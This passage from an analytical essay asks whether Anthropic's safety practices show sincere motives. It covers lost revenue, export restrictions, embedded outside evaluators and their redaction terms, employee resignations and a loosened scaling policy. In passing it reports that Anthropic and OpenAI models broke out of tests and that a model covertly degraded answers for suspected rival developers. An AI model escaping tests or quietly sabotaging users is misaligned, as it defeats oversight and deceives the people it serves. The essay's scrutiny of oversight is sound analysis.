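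Sales of Fable 5 give a very rough idea of what the wait cost. If a similar model had earned 11.4% of Anthropic's revenue for two months of the second quarter, matching Fable 5's first-month share in Ramp's data, it would have brought in about $880 million. Some of that money would have gone to older Claude models anyway. If half of it would have, the delay cost Anthropic about $440 million in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, because powerful models are expensive to run and Anthropic could use the same computers to serve other customers.

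Some of the gains were easy to foresee. Companies that get early access to a powerful model have good reason to stay close to the vendor, and few advertisements are as effective as saying that a model is too capable to sell to everyone. In the essay's words, "Even the gating became a value proposition". Mythos also gave the government a reason to talk to Anthropic again. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump had told agencies to stop using Claude, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos.

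Anthropic also avoided a possible disaster. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down a hospital in its first week, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits, new restrictions and the loss of cautious customers. An insincere company would also want to avoid this, and might choose the same test period, since two months with 200 selected users is an inexpensive way to find out what goes wrong.

Selling a powerful model also carries commercial risks, as the release of Fable 5 showed. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department restricted exports of it and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both for everyone. The government later lifted the restrictions. Nobody outside the government knows whether the February dispute influenced the decision to impose them. If it did, the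 refusal cost Anthropic more than it could have expected.

David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. He thought OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order, and that foreign customers might gradually leave. If he is right, a developer that cares only about money has more reason to delay its best models than it had in 2022, so future delays will be weaker evidence that a developer sincerely cares about safety.

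The limited release of Mythos is therefore weaker evidence than the refusal of February 26. Anthropic gave up sales, but it could foresee much of the gain and stood to lose at most a few months' revenue from one model.

A restriction can also harm competitors. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard that made its answers worse when someone appeared to be using it to develop a rival frontier system. Researchers found a description of it in the model's documentation within hours. About a day later, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. Such a rule may appeal to people who fear a race to build more powerful AI, but it would also suit a company that simply disliked competition.

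Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its safety precautions could slow its capabilities progress relative to competitors. Slower progress would cost more than a single late release, because the delays accumulate. If a company needs six months to develop each new model and safety work adds 10%, its fifth model will be three months late. By then, a competitor that started at the same point could be halfway to its next model. Because customers mostly buy the newest models, that could cost billions of dollars a year.

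Customers would have trouble rewarding caution in how a model is trained, even if they wanted to. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that markets can reward a refusal that ends in a court case, but not this kind of caution. SaferAI, an organization that rates how developers manage risk, lowered its score for Anthropic from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation continued to rise, though a single rating may not have deserved much attention from investors. If nobody rewards slower training, a company that quietly accepts it gives unusually good evidence of its sincerity.

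### Sales to Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies could buy it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than half owned by businesses based in China or another country it does not serve. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In his February statement rejecting the Pentagon's terms, Amodei said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars.

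The first estimate is more useful because the executive gave it when the policy was new, and it shows that the company expected a real loss. Anthropic's revenue was then roughly $4.5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would have been 4% to 7% of the total. As a share of revenue, that is several times the annual value of the Pentagon agreement.

As with Mythos, the lost profit was probably smaller than the lost revenue. Serving these customers would have used computing power, which Anthropic has often lacked. Suppose they paid $300 million a year and cost $150 million to serve. Anthropic would lose $60 million in profit if it could sell 60% of the freed computing power to others at the same price, and none if it could sell all of it.

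Anthropic could also expect several benefits. Some of the excluded companies were developing competing models and could have used Claude's answers to train them. Anthropic was also asking the US government to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and a company without Chinese customers can argue for that more easily. And it had signed its Pentagon agreement only two months earlier. A company that hoped to sell much more to the military could reasonably have given up $60 million a year to look like a reliable partner. The separating condition may not hold here, because an insincere company could have expected the policy to pay for itself.

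The later dispute makes this explanation somewhat less convincing. If Anthropic had cut off Chinese customers mainly to win military business, it would have been strange to give up that business five months later over two restrictions. A company can change its plans, and in September Anthropic did not know what the Pentagon would demand. But a belief that some uses of AI are too dangerous would explain both decisions, while a commercial explanation requires one motive for pleasing the Pentagon in 2025 and another for defying it in 2026.

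## Whether an insincere company could copy the strategy

An insincere AI company that wanted a reputation like Anthropic's could copy some parts of the strategy in an afternoon, but others would take years or expose things it would rather hide. The parts that are quick and easy to copy aren't evidence that a company is sincere, because any competitor that saw a profit in them would soon copy them too.

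The easiest part to copy is the language, since any company can write on its website that safety comes first. A safety policy takes more work, but competitors published theirs within months of Anthropic's. A company that can amend its policy at any time can drop a rule before it requires any sacrifice.

Published research is more expensive but still affordable. Fifty safety researchers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or about half a day of OpenAI's revenue. Some of their research would probably also improve the company's products.

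Outside evaluations are harder to fake, provided the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission. Commitments that the company can't take back and a workforce chosen for its convictions are also harder to fake.

### Why evaluators are harder to fake

Inviting evaluators costs a company little if they find nothing wrong. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance that evaluators will publish something that loses it $1 billion, and a careless company has a 60% chance. The expected cost is $100 million for the careful company and $600 million for the careless one. If the invitation brings in $400 million from reassured customers, only the careful company will make it. As with education in Spence's model, the signal works because it is less costly for those who have the hidden quality.

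If a company can remove material from the evaluators' report, inviting them may no longer distinguish a careful company from a careless one. If this right halved both companies' chances of a damaging report, the careless company's expected cost would fall to $300 million, and it would invite the evaluators too.

Even with no redactions, evaluators can judge a company's carefulness better than its sincerity. An insincere company that took good precautions because its customers demanded them would have little to fear from an inspection. But people who mainly want to avoid a disaster may care more about a company's precautions than its motives.

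### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on every leading AI company to do the same. Sam Altman responded on September 12 with the same pledge for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started receiving this access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors.

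The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), with two of the agreements at OpenAI. The OpenAI terms come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
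|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models and selected tests of their behavior |
| Company's power over the report | No veto, but can require redactions in preset categories | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Can request redactions of non-public information |
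| Other limits on publication | Anthropic decides what falls into each category | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticized OpenAI's terms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees "tell you what you're missing". If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

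OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the list. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access.

METR works at both companies, which makes its terms at each especially useful to compare. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest of its type. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it can't investigate a suspicion elsewhere in the company, as an employee might.

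Goodfire's agreement looks less like an inspection. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought the agreement resembled contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

OpenAI's program also has strengths. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This will make it harder for OpenAI's managers to hide bad news from the people who oversee them, even if the public never sees it.

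### How much the evaluators can tell the public

Anthropic's terms also allow secrecy. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers can't check, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

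Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued against relying on METR as a check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

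Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which meet part of the objection because Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. But the right to publish is worth much less if the company can end the evaluators' access after a bad report. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. If a law required the access, it would be much harder for Anthropic to revoke or for a competitor to weaken.

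The November report did cause Anthropic some trouble. According to NPR, the report's account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work prompted concern and calls for new regulation. The report came out two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when an insincere company would especially have wanted to avoid bad publicity. But some investors may have seen it as good news, because a company that develops models faster can expect to sell more of them.

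### What the speed of imitation shows

OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise within days but took nine weeks to announce the agreements, which gave the assessors less than Altman had promised. This is what one would expect if promising access is easier than granting it.

OpenAI's slow start doesn't prove that it is insincere. Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year, so it may have been better prepared. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. If OpenAI then gives assessors what Altman promised, the slow start will look more like inexperience than reluctance.

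Anthropic's openness in September also had a precedent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which they reason before answering). Apart from a few noted exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Anthropic redacted much more in November, which suggests that deeper access can turn up more evidence the public isn't allowed to see.

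OpenAI had reasons to act besides keeping up with Anthropic. Altman made the pledge after details of the break-in at Hugging Face emerged, when OpenAI badly needed to regain trust. Both companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented its program as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. An insincere company would have had good reason to invite some evaluators that fall, even if Anthropic had never done so.

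Companies have the most reason to copy a safety practice cheaply when customers can't tell the copy from the original. If a bank only asks whether a vendor has outside evaluators, a vendor that gives them six weeks of limited access can answer yes, just like one with an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI would then get most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost, and Anthropic would have a reason to weaken its own terms.

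Evaluators can make the strategy harder for an insincere company to copy by describing the limits on their work. Apollo Research considers its right to describe those limits an essential part of its agreement. Journalists and critics could compare the two programs within days because the assessors had published so many of their terms. It is unclear whether technology buyers will read these comparisons.

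### Staff as a check

A company can sign a contract with evaluators in a few weeks, but building a staff that cares about safety takes longer. Such employees can also make a broken promise expensive, even if no customer notices, because the company has to replace those who resign over it.

The risk of losing researchers restrains insincere leaders too. A workforce with strong convictions therefore makes a company's behavior easier to predict, but it also makes that behavior weaker evidence of what the leaders want. An insincere company might avoid hiring people who could obstruct it later. Or it might hire them while it was small and needed their talent, then wait until it no longer depended on them before making any decision they would oppose.

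Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic showed how much attention one employee can attract by leaving. The 27-year-old announced it in a series of posts on September 8, 2026. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself and surpass humans.

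Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days after the resignation, they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was inadequate for the pressure AI companies were under. He did not accuse Anthropic of faking that work. Researchers could see the danger, but they carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

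Coxon, who had worked at both companies, said neither was acting responsibly. That weakens the case for treating Anthropic's reputation as proof that it behaves differently. One researcher's opinion can't settle the matter, and he may have known little about some areas, such as how each company handles misuse. But he knew the speed of development well, and there he apparently saw no difference large enough to excuse Anthropic.

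Coxon's sacrifice makes him more credible. He told Axios that he had left two months before his equity was due to vest, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Someone who wanted only attention could have waited until November, received the equity and still had an audience.

Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

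A company that cared only about its image would probably have tried to stop a senior employee from saying this a few months before selling shares, so Anthropic's tolerance is some evidence of honesty. But Anthropic may have had little choice, since punishing Hubinger would have drawn even more attention to Coxon's accusations.

Dario Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. He then published the plan that included embedded evaluators, though it did not stop Anthropic from building more powerful models. The timing suggests the resignation may have added to the pressure on Anthropic. Amodei could also have been preparing the plan for weeks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of tests.

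Customers hardly reacted. The share of businesses in Ramp's index that paid Anthropic barely moved in September and rose in October. Investors were not put off either. Anthropic held its record public offering only ten weeks after Coxon resigned.

### Whether growth weakens the check

Even assuming nobody left in the meantime, more than four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. These newcomers may care about safety as much as the early staff did, but many joined a famous, fast-growing company whose shares were an obvious attraction.

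Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Former employees may be unusually dissatisfied, and five people are too few to represent 5,000. But one would expect a company that grew this quickly to struggle to preserve its culture.

Employees' power to hold a company to its promises depends on how many important people would resign if it broke them, so that power does not always weaken when committed employees become a smaller share of the staff. If 300 of 400 researchers would resign, the company might not survive. If it grows to 2,000 researchers and the same 300 would resign, it would lose 15% of them and could probably carry on. But if those 300 include the only people who understand how to train its best model, the company still has to listen to them.

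Large shareholdings also weaken the check. An employee with $40 million in unvested shares has to give them up to resign, as Coxon gave up his. One whose shares have vested can leave without losing them, but might still hesitate to criticize the company publicly because a scandal would lower their value.

Once employees can sell their shares, the effect may reverse, because someone with $40 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle and never work again. The check that employees provide may therefore be weakest just before their shares vest and stronger afterwards, if the people who care most about safety are still there.

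Anthropic also faces criticism from people who once vouched for it. Steven Adler, who now helps run an organization that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

These critics understand the technology better than most customers, so an insincere company would find them harder to fool. But their criticism is not always about sincerity, since someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone would want Anthropic to stop even if its leaders meant what they said.

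### The promise Anthropic loosened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop developing more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The company removed that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world might end up less safe if one careful company paused while others pressed ahead.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who had long seen Anthropic's talk of safety as marketing, called the revision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business".

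Khlaaf's explanation doesn't fit easily with Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms the same week, since a company eager to look open for business could have signed. But keeping two restrictions on military use put contracts at risk, while keeping the promise to stop could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers. A company might accept the first risk but not the second.

The revision by itself is also weak evidence of motive. A sincere company might conclude that stopping alone would protect nobody, so the safety value (V) it saw in a pause would be close to zero. An insincere company would drop the promise because keeping it was expensive, but could give the same explanation.

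Anthropic's revenue and its share of businesses in Ramp's index both rose that spring, so there is no sign in the public figures that many customers left. Nobody seems to have published a count of employees who resigned over the revision, but the company kept growing quickly. Coxon left more than six months later, and he complained more about the race between companies than about any particular policy.

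This was a poor test of how much a broken promise hurts a company, because the Pentagon dispute won Anthropic many admirers in the same days. Someone disappointed by the revised policy could also have been impressed by the refusal. Customers also had new models to consider, and many business users had probably never heard of the policy.

If the penalty really was small, the reason may be that customers were not paying for the promise to stop, which mostly protected other people. Or they may have found Anthropic's explanation reasonable. They also may not have seen the revision as a betrayal, since Anthropic announced it instead of secretly breaking the rule.

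In Klein and Leffler's model, customers never trust a company again after it cheats. A company can avoid this punishment by openly revising its rules instead of breaking them, and it can do this more than once. Suppose its reputation is worth $90 million and each small revision destroys 2% of what remains. Ten revisions would destroy about $16 million of that value, while a single flagrant violation would destroy all of it, and by the tenth revision the company might have removed every rule that cost it money.

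A small penalty would also give Anthropic less selfish reason to keep its remaining rules. If it kept an expensive one anyway, that would be better evidence of sincerity than if customers were watching closely. But people who depend on the rule would have little protection if Anthropic's leaders changed their minds.

### Whether motive matters if safety pays

Critics of Anthropic can argue that a strategy proves nothing about a company's motive if an insincere company could copy it. This is the motive thesis again, and it holds for any practice that earns back its cost.

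Anthropic's defenders can reply that imitation is the aim of a race to the top. If OpenAI lets evaluators test its models because it wants to win back customers, the evaluators can still find dangerous behavior. Similarly, a company that prevents a cyberattack protects people whatever its motive.

The reply is right about profitable practices, but it doesn't cover the unprofitable ones. Suppose there are ten safety practices, each costing a company $50 million a year. Six bring in more than that and four bring in less. Insincere competitors will copy only the six. If these prevent most of the harm, the race to the top has largely succeeded, whatever anyone's motives. If preventing the worst dangers depends on the other four, the race doesn't reduce those dangers.

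The commercial return on a safety practice can also change once every developer has copied it. No customer will choose Anthropic for its evaluators if every developer has equally good ones. But a company that dropped its evaluators would then look suspicious, so developers might keep theirs for fear of losing business.

Harm to third parties is one area where competition may not help. Chakravorti compared Anthropic's prospectus with his 103-entry public register of AI risks. One entry describes a Polish doctor who lost skills after relying too much on an algorithm. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills.

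As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti wrote that its disclosures described effort rather than results. An insincere company could easily publish a similar report. The "Public Risk Statement" he proposed would be harder for such a company to publish, because it would have to show who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

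The largest conflict is over the speed of development. According to Mowshowitz, the S-1 puts AI that improves AI at the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Of the measures Amodei proposed in September, Anthropic was willing to adopt only embedded evaluators on its own.

Evaluators are affordable, and OpenAI has at least partly copied their use. Slowing down alone could cost a company billions of dollars, and no customer has offered to make up the difference. If Anthropic slowed down, a competitor would be more likely to take the lost business than to follow its example. A race to the top can't spread this kind of precaution, because no company has a commercial reason to take it first.

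Motive also matters where outsiders can't check what a company does. Anthropic decides which of METR's evidence is too sensitive to publish. A sincere company would use this power to withhold information that could help a reckless competitor. An insincere one might also hide embarrassing findings, and the redacted report could look the same either way.

Support for a law to slow development would be a better test of motive, because such a law could remove Anthropic's reason for not slowing down alone. An insincere company would support a law that hurt its competitors more than itself, but it would be much less likely to support one that made it lose its lead.
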